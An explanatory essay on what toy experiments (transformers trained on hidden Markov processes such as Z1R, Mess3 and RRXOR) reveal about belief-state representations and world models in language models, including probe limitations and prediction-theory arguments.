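# What toy generative-process experiments can tell us about world models in language models

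## What toy processes, belief states and world models are

Toy generative-process experiments study what a neural network learns about the source of its training data. A researcher defines an artificial source of sequences, such as a random process with three hidden states, a formal grammar or the rules of a board game. The researcher then trains a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, on sequences from that source and looks for traces of the source in the network's internal activity. "Toy" means that the source is small and that the researcher knows its rules and hidden states completely.

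The experiments bear on a dispute about natural-language models, which are pretrained on ordinary human text. One view is that such a model only matches statistical patterns among words, much as if it had counted how often "dog" and "cat" follow the same phrase. The other is that learning to predict text well leads a network to build a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of whatever generates the data, which it uses to predict. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the purely statistical picture no longer fits the evidence, though they add that shallow heuristics and more sophisticated mechanisms coexist in the same network. The dispute is hard to settle partly because its terms are unclear. In *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, Adam Shai, who works on toy processes, told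 Filan that understanding and world models are "slippery concepts" and that people keep having the same conversation about them. To address this, Shai starts with a source whose hidden structure is known, works out what a good predictor of it would need, and then looks for that inside the network.

### Next-token prediction and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in toy data, single symbols such as 0 and 1. In pretraining, its only task is to assign a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far, across an enormous number of sequences. After each attempt, an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next, without using any labels for grammar, board positions or hidden states.

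Inside a transformer, every token position has a vector called the residual stream, which starts as a fixed encoding of the token (its embedding). Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. The attention part of a layer brings in information from earlier positions, and the multi-layer perceptron transforms the vector at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the residual stream at any layer equals the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Because layers pass information to one another through the residual stream, it is the natural place to look for a representation that later layers could use.

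### Hidden Markov models and belief states

A hidden Markov model, or HMM, is a process that moves among hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a visible token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can at best hold a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states given the tokens so far. Ray, Riechers and Shai, of the research organisation Simplex, introduce the idea with two biased coins. Someone secretly picks one and keeps flipping it, and the observer has to work out which it is. Suppose coin A lands heads three times in four and coin B one time in four. An observer who thinks both coins equally likely at first should put 75% on coin A after one head and 90% after two.

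With coins, only the counts matter, but in most sources the order of the tokens matters too. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses an example small enough to work through by hand. Its Zero-One-Random process (Z1R) emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. The process has three hidden states. S0 always emits 0 and moves to S1; S1 always emits 1 and moves to SR; SR emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves back to S0.

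Suppose an observer knows these rules but arrives in the middle of a sequence, and so gives each state a probability of 1/3. The first token is a 1. S0 cannot have emitted it. S1 always emits a 1 and SR does so half the time, so S1 is twice as likely as SR to have been the source. If the process was in S1, it is now in SR, and if it was in SR, it is now in S0. The observer should therefore assign probability 2/3 to SR, where the next token is a random bit, and 1/3 to S0, where the next token is a 0. Now a second 1 arrives. S0 cannot have emitted it, so the process must have been in SR and must now be in S0. The observer is now certain of the state and will remain so, because each state of Z1R has only one successor.

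The same reasoning works for any HMM once it is put into matrices. Each token x has a matrix Tₓ, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. Write the belief as a row of numbers, η. On seeing x, the observer multiplies η by the matrix for x and then divides by the total, so that the probabilities again sum to one:

η′ = ηTₓ / (sum of the entries of ηTₓ)

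This is Bayes' rule, and the divisor is the probability the observer gave to x before seeing it. For Z1R, with the states in the order S0, S1, SR, the rows of T₁ are (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1/2, 0, 0). Multiplying (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) by T₁ gives (1/6, 0, 1/3). The entries sum to 1/2, and dividing by that sum gives (1/3, 0, 2/3), as before. Multiplying by T₁ again gives (1/3, 0, 0), and dividing by its sum, 1/3, gives (1, 0, 0).

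Carrying this through for every possible sequence yields only seven beliefs:

| Tokens seen | Belief in S0, S1, SR | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the token after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

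An observer who has seen no tokens, one who has seen 1 then 0, and one who has seen 0 then 1 all think the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but their forecasts for the token after that differ. A belief state therefore contains more information than a next-token forecast, and a network could in principle represent the forecast without representing the belief state.

The probability distributions over three states form a triangle, called the simplex, in which each corner represents certainty about one state. Z1R's seven belief states are seven points in this triangle, and their arrangement is the process's belief geometry. Mess3, another process with three states, has infinitely many belief states, which form a fractal.

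Experimenters use artificial sources because they can calculate exactly what an ideal observer would believe at each position in a sequence. For any sequence from Z1R, they can compare those beliefs with the network's activations at the same positions. They do the calculation before the experiment, so the results can contradict the prediction. They can't do this calculation for ordinary text, such as a newspaper article, because nobody has a list of the hidden states behind it or the matrices for moving among them.

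### What a probe can and cannot show

Researchers usually make this comparison with a linear probe. They record activations at many positions, pair each with the known quantity, and fit the linear map that best predicts the quantity from the activations. Shai and colleagues used ordinary regression to predict the belief state from the residual stream. The common measure of fit is R², the share of the quantity's variation that the map explains. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The map should be scored on sequences that were not used to fit it.

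A high score shows that the information is present and that a simple map can extract it, but not that training put it there. Ray and colleagues recovered the belief states of a toy source from a trained transformer with an R² of about 0.985, but an untrained network gave about 0.45. The untrained network scores above zero because its random weights preserve some scrambled information about the input, which contains evidence about the hidden state. The gap between the two scores is therefore better evidence of learning than the higher score alone.

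The raw input can contain more information about the state of a system than one might expect. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, cite a theorem of Floris Takens that, under mild conditions, a window of 2n + 1 successive one-number readings from a system with n dimensions contains a smoothly deformed copy of the system's full state. They therefore call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple map recovers it from the raw input. Word statistics pose the same problem for natural-language models. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, represented place names by static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context, and still predicted the places' coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Probes on Meta's language model Llama-2 had reached 0.88 to 0.91, so the language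 model does add something, but much of that score was available without it.

A probe sometimes computes part of the answer itself instead of just reading it from the model's activations. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, tried to recover the locations of objects in simple generated stories about people who carry things between rooms. A linear probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, got 42.0% of the locations right. A decoder with a learned model of how states change from sentence to sentence, and a fixed rule that a carried object moves with its carrier, got 98.1%. With the rule but without the model of change, the decoder got 46.2%. The activations were identical in all three cases, so the differences in score come from the decoders and their training labels, and the highest score cannot be credited to the language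 model alone. To guard against this, Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that works, along with a control task in which researchers train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels.

Even when a probe gives a clean result, the network may not use what the probe finds, since activations can contain information that no later layer uses. Testing this requires an intervention, which means changing the activations and observing the output. Steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream. Removal subtracts the activation's component along the probe's direction w, which turns h into h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. Patching replaces part of the activation with the corresponding part from a different input. If the output then changes as the proposed interpretation predicts, the representation contributes to the output.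 A null result is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues note, a redundant copy or an alternative pathway may preserve the behaviour after a removal.

A probe can read information from a trained model's activations without showing that the model uses it. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested six sizes of the Pythia language model at eight points in training. Linear probes could read the target variables almost perfectly from the earliest of these points, yet pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no clear effect on the answers in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training point. Xun deliberately chose the weakest kind of steering, an addition at a single site, so the result is evidence against using the probe's direction to control the answers, but it leaves stronger interventions untested. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a finer-grained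 test on a model that judged factual statements. Removing internal features that both the probe and the model's output depended on flipped the output much more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models trained to count objects, patching some middle-layer activations changed the model's answer even though probes recovered little about the count from them. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a representation is absent.

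### Four claims behind "the model has a world model"

People who say that a model has a world model may be making any of four claims:

1. Decodability: a simple map recovers the state of the source from the model's activations.
2. Use: the model's output depends on that representation, so that changing it changes the output in the predicted way.
3. Generalisation: the model behaves correctly, in accordance with the state and rules of the source, on inputs unlike those it met in training.
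4. Transfer: what holds for networks trained on toy sources also holds for models trained on natural language.

Li and colleagues propose that a network contains a world model only if the model is decodable, meaning that a simple function of the network's activations gives the same result as a simple description of the world that produced the input. The model must also be learned, and it must be "emergent", meaning that no equally simple function could compute it from the network's output. Z1R shows why emergence matters. If every belief led to a different next-token forecast, a network might seem to represent beliefs when it only represented its forecasts. But three of the beliefs in the table give the same even-chance forecast, so a network that distinguishes them must represent more than its next-token forecast.

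As an example of a network using what it represents, Li and colleagues cite a 2017 network that had learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable. When the researchers fixed that neuron at one value, the network wrote positive text, and at another value it wrote negative text. The neuron controls one recognisable aspect of the output, but it is far from a complete model of the reviewer because it does not determine which character comes next. Shai and colleagues stated explicitly that their 2024 experiments had established that the network represented belief states, but had not directly tested whether it used them for Bayesian updating.

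Generalisation needs separate evidence, because a system can perform well on familiar inputs without having a world model. A lookup table, for example, could predict every position in tic-tac-toe. Even a network that uses a representation of the state may fail to generalise, because it may also rely on brittle shortcuts, as researchers found in one trained on Othello moves. The "inductive bias probe" in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) starts with a postulated set of states and a rule that assigns each input to one of them, then examines how a pretrained model behaves as it adapts to new tasks. If the model has learned those states, its answers on new tasks should depend on the state assigned to each input.

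The toy experiments cannot establish on their own that their results transfer to natural-language models, which is the claim that matters most outside the laboratory. The sources in the 2024 study had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas a modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. Shai and colleagues expect that for natural language the belief simplex would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so any representation of it would have to be compressed in a way their experiments did not explore. Li and colleagues speculate that a general-purpose system can at most have "local" world models, each explaining the system's behaviour only for some range of inputs. If so, a researcher who finds one in a natural-language model would still have to determine which inputs it covers.

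## What prediction theory says a model must represent

One argument for expecting a language model to contain a world model is that a network cannot predict a source well unless it tracks the source's hidden state. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) make a strong version of this argument in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, writing that transformers that minimise next-token loss "must internally represent" the probabilities of the entire future. (The loss is the average, over all tokens, of −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in bits.) The first step of the argument, that the belief state is enough to predict every future, has a short proof. The second, that a good predictor must therefore represent the belief state, holds for some networks but not strictly for transformers.

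### Why a belief state is enough

To find the probability that an HMM produces a given sequence, start from the initial belief η₀, multiply by the matrix for each token in turn, and add up the entries of the result. Write T_past for the product of the matrices for the tokens already seen, T_future for the product for some continuation, and **1** for the column of ones that adds up the entries. Dividing the probability of the whole sequence by the probability of its first part gives

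P(future | past) = η₀ T_past T_future **1** / (η₀ T_past **1**) = η T_future **1**

where η is the belief state after the past tokens. On the right-hand side the past appears only inside η. Two contexts with the same belief therefore give the same probability to every continuation, however long. In Z1R, an observer who has read 1, 1 and an observer who has read 0, 1, 0 both know that the process is in S0, and both expect a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. No other fact about the two contexts could improve either forecast.

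Because the formula is linear in η, beliefs that are close together in the belief geometry also give similar forecasts. If one observer holds the belief (0.5, 0.5, 0) and another holds (0.6, 0.4, 0), their probabilities for any particular continuation differ by at most 0.1.

Different beliefs can give identical forecasts. If an experimenter rewrote Z1R with two interchangeable copies of S0, shifting probability from one copy to the other would move the belief to a different point without changing the forecast. To predict, an observer only needs to distinguish pasts that lead to different futures. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many HMMs generate the same sequences, and they expect a network to learn beliefs over the states of a minimal one.

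### Why next-token training does not strictly require one

A next-token forecast contains less information than a belief state, as Z1R illustrated, and often has fewer dimensions. The source that Ray and colleagues used has six hidden states and three tokens, so beliefs about its hidden state vary in five dimensions, while next-token forecasts vary in only two. For Z1R, beliefs vary in two dimensions and forecasts in one.

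The usual argument for keeping the rest of the belief is that it will matter later. Two pasts that call for the same forecast now may call for different forecasts after a few more tokens, and a network that has thrown the difference away will then do worse. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, show where this reasoning breaks down, using a source that produces only two sequences, ACA and BCB, with equal probability. They write down a next-token predictor whose final vector, the one from which it computes its forecast, takes these values:

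| Tokens read | Next token | Token after that | Final vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | A | (−1, 1) |
| B | C | B | (−1, 1) |
| A, C | A | – | (1, −1) |
| B, C | B | – | (1, 1) |

Whether a sequence opens with A or B, the next token is the same, but the token after that differs. The predictor's final vector is the same after either opening letter. Its loss is one bit on the opening letter, which is unpredictable, and zero on every later token, so its total loss is as low as possible. But the final vector after the opening letter is not a belief state, because it lacks the information about how the sequence ends.

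A recurrent network could not do this. It reads one token at a time and computes its state from only the previous state and the new token. If its state is the same after A and B, it is also the same after AC and BC. The network can then do no better than give each ending a probability of 1/2, for a loss of one bit. To reach the minimum loss, it has to keep the opening letter in its state after reading the C, although the letter does not help predict the C. A transformer can instead use attention at the C to look back at the opening letter.

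The counterexample concerns only the final vector. Shai and colleagues were more careful. They called the implication for transformers "much less obvious" than for recurrent networks, and hypothesised that the belief must be present somewhere across the layers at each position. This is not strictly necessary either. With the longer sequences ACCA and BCCB, a transformer needs the opening letter at the second C, where it predicts the ending, and it can retrieve that letter directly from the first position. At the first C the next token is always another C, so no layer at that position needs to contain any information about the opening letter. The network as a whole still has access to everything an ideal observer knows, since the earlier tokens remain available, but it need not combine that information into a belief at every position.

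Training a model to predict several tokens ahead does not remove the problem. Hu and colleagues consider four equally likely sequences, DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. After D the next two letters match, and after S they differ. But in both cases each letter on its own is equally likely to be A or B, so a model that predicts each position separately can treat D and S alike. A belief state must distinguish D from S because it determines the probability of the two letters together.

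A different training objective does give a guarantee. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trains a small extra network to predict the transformer's next final-layer vector from its current one and the next token. If this prediction and the next-token forecast are both perfect, the whole future can be generated from the current vector by repeatedly forecasting a token and updating the vector, so the vector must be a belief state.

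Teoh and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training on simulated taxi routes through Manhattan. Both models always chose legal next turns on familiar routes. The final vectors had an effective dimension of 160 in the ordinary transformer and 53 in the one trained with the extra objective. When two routes reached the same intersection with the same destination, the ordinary model continued them identically in 65% of cases and the other model in 71%. An exact belief state would give 100%, so despite the guarantee for a perfect optimum, the extra objective improved consistency only slightly. It had a larger effect on compactness, which suggests that ordinary training had left a good deal of detail about the route in the final vectors that a summary of the taxi's position would not need.

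### Which distinctions lower the loss

If next-token training does not dictate what each vector contains, it still constrains what a good model can afford to confuse. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, works out this constraint exactly. Assume a finite list of world states, each of which fixes the probabilities of the next token in every context. An encoding assigns a code to each state and may give several states the same code. A decoder then sees the code and the context, and forecasts the next token. For states that share a code, the best available forecast is the average of their next-token distributions, weighted by how probable each state is. The lowest loss that the encoding allows is

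L* = H(Y | C, W) + E_c [ Σₓ πₓ JSₓ(c) ]

The first term is the randomness in the next token Y that remains even for someone who knows both the context C and the world state W. In the second term, E_c is an average over training contexts, πₓ is the total probability of the states with code x, and JSₓ(c) is the Jensen-Shannon divergence among their next-token distributions in context c. This divergence is the average number of extra bits of loss that an observer incurs by predicting with the states' average distribution instead of each state's own. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, so the excess loss is zero if and only if states with the same code have the same next-token distribution in essentially every training context.

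Suppose two equally likely world states give different next-token probabilities in one context out of ten. In those contexts, the next token is "yes" with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.1 in the other. A model that merges the states can do no better than give "yes" probability 0.5, which raises its expected loss by 0.53 bits in those contexts and by 0.053 bits on average across all contexts. If the states differed in one context out of a million, the average increase would be about half a millionth of a bit, and if they differed in no training context, it would be zero.

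An optimal model can therefore keep or merge distinctions that training never rewards. Merging them gives the simplest optimal encoding, so any pressure towards simplicity favours merging. Dalla Riva models this pressure as a penalty of β for each bit of information in the code. Separating the two states above adds one bit to the code and reduces the loss by 0.053 bits, so it is worthwhile only if β is below 0.053. Rarely useful distinctions become unstable at a much lower β. This penalty is assumed rather than derived from how networks train. It is an open question whether gradient descent, the usual optimisation procedure, exerts this kind of pressure strongly enough to matter.

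Some of the distinctions at risk are important. Dalla Riva suggests that the validity of a mathematical argument, the correctness of code and the consistency of a long text may each have only a weak effect on next-token statistics. One experiment used small transformers trained on code in Lisp, a programming language that relies on nested brackets, and measured how much lower their loss was on properly bracketed code than on the same code with its brackets shuffled. The difference was −0.002 when all brackets were deleted from the training code, 0.46 when they were left in a tenth of it, and 0.78 when they were left throughout. The first result is unsurprising, since the training code contained no brackets. The second is more informative, because keeping brackets in a tenth of the code produced over half of the full effect, without any label to mark which code was balanced.

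Dalla Riva defines an encoding by the model's behaviour, so the theorem does not fix the argument about transformers. Under this definition, a model separates two world states if its outputs differ between them in contexts that appear in training. The predictor for ACA and BCB meets this standard because it predicts different endings, even though its final vector after the first letter is the same in both cases. An optimal model's outputs must reflect every distinction that affects the training loss, but the theorem does not establish which layer holds the distinction, whether a linear probe can find it, or how far apart the model's representations of the two states are.

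### What it means that every source has an HMM

Ordinary text does not look like the output of a process with three hidden states, but advocates of the belief-state approach correctly point out that an HMM can describe any source of tokens if it is allowed infinitely many states. The simplest such HMM uses the entire text so far as its hidden state. From the state "the cat", it emits "sat" with the probability the source gives it and moves to the state "the cat sat". This HMM reproduces the source exactly, but its observer is always certain of the state, and the belief state is a copy of the text. The description therefore does not help a researcher determine whether a model tracks a speaker's intentions or the location of an object. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, accordingly note that the theory stays "nontrivial"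 only if the number of states is finite.

An infinite HMM can still be useful when we know the rules behind the data. For strings of matched parentheses, Shai and colleagues describe an infinite chain of states, which one can read as a count of the parentheses still open. This gives researchers a specific prediction to test in a network. For natural language, the general theorem guarantees that some set of states exists but doesn't specify what they are.

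Some evidence suggests that no small finite set of hidden states would suffice for natural text. In a finite HMM, the mutual information between two tokens (the number of bits that one gives about the other) must fall exponentially with the distance between them or settle at a constant. It cannot follow a power law, which falls much more slowly over long distances. *Autocorrelations Decay in Texts and Applicability Limits of Language Models* (2023) presents this limit for Markov processes, whose states are visible, and a proof that grammars with nested phrases can produce a power law. The limit also applies to HMMs because tokens cannot share more information than the hidden states behind them. In *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, Lin and Tegmark (2016) found roughly power-law decay in natural text and concluded that HMMs approximate it poorly.

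Later measurements are less clear-cut. In Wikipedia text, *Mutual Information Scaling and Expressive Power of Sequence Models* (2019) reports an exponential fall over the first ten characters or so and a power law between about 50 and 1,000. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) disputes the method. Its own curves fall exponentially for ten characters and then almost level off, which is easy to mistake for a power law. *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025) measures parts of speech instead of characters and finds that a power law fits better than an exponential, with reduced chi-squared values of 0.26 and 0.98 (lower is closer). However, a value of 0.98 would not normally rule out the exponential. An HMM with enough states can also imitate a power law over any limited range, so these results don't rule out an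 HMM for documents of bounded length, but they suggest it would need a very large number of states.

Hidden states also don't always give the most compact description. Riechers and colleagues discuss sources that no finite HMM can generate, but that can be described exactly in a few dimensions if the matrices may contain negative numbers and the vector η need not be a list of probabilities. The update rule keeps its form, and η still determines the probability of every future, but it can't be read as "70% likely to be in state A". The networks they trained on such sources came to represent these lower-dimensional geometries. So even in a toy experiment, the theory identifies a summary of what the past implies about the future, and the named hidden states are one way to express it.

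### Why the theory does not fix the geometry

A network can also store the same summary in different forms. In the two-coin example, one coin lands heads three times in four and the other one time in four. After seeing n more heads than tails, an observer who initially considered the coins equally likely should assign probability p = 1/(1 + 3⁻ⁿ) to the first. The numbers n and p contain the same information, but successive values of n are evenly spaced, while the corresponding values of p get closer together near 0 and 1. Storing n makes updating easier, since each flip adds or subtracts one, but a network that stores p can forecast more directly, because the probability of heads is 1/4 + p/2. A linear probe for p would fit perfectly only if the network stored p.

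Ray and colleagues concede the general point in a footnote. Their predicted geometry follows from two assumptions: that the network updates its representation linearly, apart from normalisation, and that it reads probabilities off linearly. Without these, a network trained on their mixture of two sources could use one number for which source is active and two for the belief within each source. This representation also has five dimensions and carries the same information, but no linear map can convert it into the predicted one, because the conversion multiplies each source's belief by the probability of that source. The transformer architecture does not guarantee the second assumption, because its last step computes a linear score for each token and then exponentiates and normalises the scores. The probabilities are therefore not a linear function of the final vector.

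If a network rotates or stretches the whole belief geometry, a linear probe can undo the change. If the network encodes the geometry nonlinearly, a linear probe may fail even though the network holds all the relevant information. Shai and colleagues cite an example that uses the Random-Random-XOR process (RRXOR), which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. A transformer with hand-set weights predicts this process perfectly, but the belief geometry is not linearly present in it. Prediction theory therefore can't settle whether trained networks will represent the geometry linearly, and when they do, it is because training found that solution. Ray and colleagues add that the geometry emerges most cleanly when the initial weights are small.

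Only some sources let an experiment distinguish a network that keeps the full belief from one that keeps only what its next forecast needs. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) compares two shapes that a network might use to represent a source with several parts. In the paper's sources, the belief about each part corresponds one to one with the forecast of that part's next symbol, so the experiments can distinguish the two shapes but not the two kinds of network. Distinguishing the networks requires a source without this correspondence, such as Z1R or RRXOR.

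## Transformers trained on a single hidden Markov model

Prediction theory doesn't settle whether a trained transformer represents belief states, or in what form, so the question has to be tested by experiment. Shai and colleagues ran the founding experiment in 2024. They chose a source whose belief geometry is so intricate that finding the same geometry in the transformer would be hard to attribute to chance.

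### The Mess3 experiment

Mess3 has three hidden states, which we can call A, B and C after the token each is most likely to emit. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the letter of the state it is now in with probability 0.85, or either of the other two letters with probability 0.075 each. The rows of the matrix for token A are therefore (0.765, 0.00375, 0.00375), (0.0425, 0.0675, 0.00375) and (0.0425, 0.00375, 0.0675), where 0.765 is 0.9 × 0.85.

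An observer who starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and reads an A should move to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A raises the probability of the first state to 0.97. The order of the tokens matters, since reading A then B leads to (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), while reading B then A leads to (0.59, 0.36, 0.05). Unlike an observer of Z1R, this observer never becomes certain of the state.

Repeating this update produces the fractal. Reading an A moves every point of the belief triangle into a smaller triangle with one corner close to certainty about A, and reading a B or C does the same for its own corner. After two tokens, the belief lies in one of nine smaller triangles inside those three, and after three tokens, it lies in one of 27, and so on. Shai and colleagues calculated the resulting pattern before looking for it in a network.

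Their transformer had four layers, a 64-dimensional residual stream, one attention head per layer and a context of ten tokens. They trained it for a million epochs on batches of 64 freshly generated sequences. They then ran every possible input through it and fitted a linear probe to predict the belief state from the residual stream after the last layer. Projected onto the plane given by the probe, the activations reproduced the fractal, including much of its fine detail. The probe's mean squared error was about 0.0004.

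Several controls support this result. When Shai and colleagues repeated the fit at earlier points in training, the fractal emerged gradually, and the error fell along with the network's loss. Over 1,000 random splits, a map fitted to only 20% of the inputs did about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each input had the wrong one, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle, which shows that the method cannot produce a fractal from arbitrary activations.

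These controls don't rule out the possibility that the network represents only its next-token forecasts. In Mess3, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state A, and the same holds for B and C. The forecasts therefore form the same fractal as the beliefs at a smaller scale, so a network that represented only forecasts could pass the test. The experiment also provides little evidence about unfamiliar inputs. There are only 59,049 possible ten-token sequences, so the network must have been trained on the likely ones many times. The researchers held back 80% of the inputs when fitting the probe, but these inputs were not new to the network.

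### RRXOR and the spread across layers

RRXOR, in which every third bit is the XOR of the two random bits before it, can distinguish beliefs about the hidden state from predictions of the next bit. It has five hidden states: one before the first random bit, two after it (one for each value of the bit), and two before the third bit (one for each value it must take). In each of the first three states, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but an observer must tell these states apart to predict later bits. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs, each a point in a four-dimensional simplex.

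For the RRXOR process, Shai and colleagues compared the distances between pairs of beliefs with the distances between the network's representations of those beliefs, and found an R² of 0.95. When they used distances between next-token forecasts instead of beliefs, the R² was 0.31. The network had therefore kept distinctions that it did not need to predict the next token. This is stronger evidence than the Mess3 fractal, although less visually striking. Shai and colleagues' first public account described only Mess3, and Adam Shai later said that leaving out RRXOR was the most concrete thing to change in it.

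The regression recovered the RRXOR geometry only when the activations from all layers were concatenated, not from any single layer. Its absence from the last layer is unsurprising, since a network can merge beliefs there that give the same next-token prediction. In Mess3 no two beliefs give the same prediction, and the geometry survives to the last layer. The absence from each earlier layer needs a different explanation. Perhaps a transformer never assembles the whole belief in one place because it can attend to earlier tokens.

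The RRXOR result is weaker evidence about mechanism because its regression used all the layers at once. Such a regression can combine pieces of the belief state that the network itself never combines, so later computations may not use a complete belief state.

### How attention approximates Bayesian updating

The exact rule for updating beliefs multiplies the matrices for the tokens in order, so it is recurrent, with each new belief depending on the one before. A single layer of attention cannot do this, because it processes positions in parallel. In the first layer, a head adds up one contribution from each earlier position, and each contribution depends on the token at that position and not on the tokens before it.

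Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues worked out the nearest thing it can do in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*. Let π be the belief before any tokens, and let p(z) be the belief after reading the token z alone. Let T be the sum of the matrices for all tokens, which carries a belief forward one step when the observer does not see what was emitted. At position d, the constrained belief is

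r = π + Σₛ (p(zₛ)Tᵈ⁻ˢ − π)

where s runs over all positions up to d. Each term is the correction that one token would justify if it were the only token the observer had seen, carried forward to the present. The terms do not depend on each other, so attention can compute them in parallel and add them up.

In Mess3 the carrying forward is simple. If x is the probability of moving to each other state, every step shrinks a correction by the factor 1 − 3x, so

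r = π + Σₛ (1 − 3x)ᵈ⁻ˢ (p(zₛ) − π)

Suppose x is 0.15 and each state emits its own letter with probability α = 0.6. The factor is then 0.55. One A raises the belief in state A from 0.333 to 0.600, a correction of 0.267. After a second A, the constrained belief is 0.333 + 0.267 + 0.55 × 0.267 = 0.747, close to the exact value of 0.735. But in a long run of As, the constrained belief levels off at 0.93 and the exact one at 0.82, because the constrained update weights each A as if it were the only evidence. With the values that Shai and colleagues used in 2024 (x = 0.05 and α = 0.85), two As would give state A a value of 1.29. The constrained belief can therefore leave the triangle of valid probabilities, and a later part of the network has to correct it.

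To test this, the researchers trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 with many settings of α and x. Between the attention and the multi-layer perceptron, the activations formed a fractal that resembled the one the equation predicts and differed from the belief geometry. The perceptron then transformed it into the belief geometry. As the theory also predicts, the attention weight on a token n places back was roughly proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ, almost regardless of which tokens the sequence contained, and the vectors the head added for the three tokens pointed to the corners of a triangle.

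The theory also predicts when one attention head is not enough. If x is above 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative and the corrections alternate in sign. At x = 0.5, for example, the process never stays in the same state, so an A is evidence for state A now, evidence against it one step later, and weaker evidence for it two steps later. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head cannot produce this pattern. One-head transformers learned an incomplete geometry and predicted worse, while two-head transformers recovered the full geometry by having the heads add vectors in opposite directions. Changing the architecture changed performance as predicted, which is better evidence about mechanism than a regression on a trained network.

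The account's predicted intermediate shapes closely match the actual ones only for α between 0.2 and 0.6, where single tokens are fairly weak evidence and adding up separate corrections is a reasonable approximation. The 2024 experiment used an α of 0.85, which is outside that range. At the first two positions in a sequence, the token embeddings have the opposite sign from the predicted one, and the researchers do not know why. They also do not have an equation for what the perceptron does.

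The equation also fails to explain RRXOR. A single RRXOR bit on its own gives no information about the hidden state a step or more later, because the structure lies in combinations of bits. Every term except the latest is therefore zero, so the constrained belief would not depend on any earlier token. A network that predicts RRXOR well must use some other computation, probably over several layers.

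### Sources that no finite HMM can generate

Riechers and colleagues also trained networks on sources that no finite HMM can generate. One of these, the Bloch Walk, emits four tokens and can be generated by a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory. A finite HMM has only finitely many states of certainty, but a qubit has a continuum of them. We can picture these states as the surface of a ball, with uncertain beliefs inside. Only a flat disc through the ball matters for the Bloch Walk, so an observer can calculate the probability of any future sequence of tokens from two numbers, the coordinates of a point on the disc.

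An observer with no context starts at the centre and gives each token a probability of 1/4. Reading a 0 moves the point up, a 1 moves it down, a 2 moves it to one side and a 3 to the other. With the experiment's settings, a single 0 moves the point 27% of the way to the edge and raises the probability of another 0 to 0.269.

The networks learned the compact description. Riechers and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer and three kinds of recurrent network on eight-token sequences, then fitted a linear map from the activations of all layers to the disc. They did the same for Mess3, for a second quantum source, and for the Moon process. The Moon process is called "post-quantum" because neither a finite HMM nor a finite quantum memory can generate it, although a vector of three numbers is enough to predict it. In the transformer and one of the recurrent networks, the angles between pairs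 of beliefs matched the theoretical ones with an R² of 0.99 to 1.00 on the three sources analysed this way. For classical models that approximate the quantum and post-quantum sources by remembering three tokens, the R² was between 0.36 and 0.56. The fit was poor for untrained networks.

These networks store ordinary numbers and are not physically quantum. The word "quantum" describes the smallest model of the data. Riechers and colleagues say that neural networks will not replace quantum computers in this way, because the number of values they need to store can grow exponentially with the number of qubits.

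Anyone who looks for world models in larger networks by searching for discrete states could therefore miss a good representation that has no such states.

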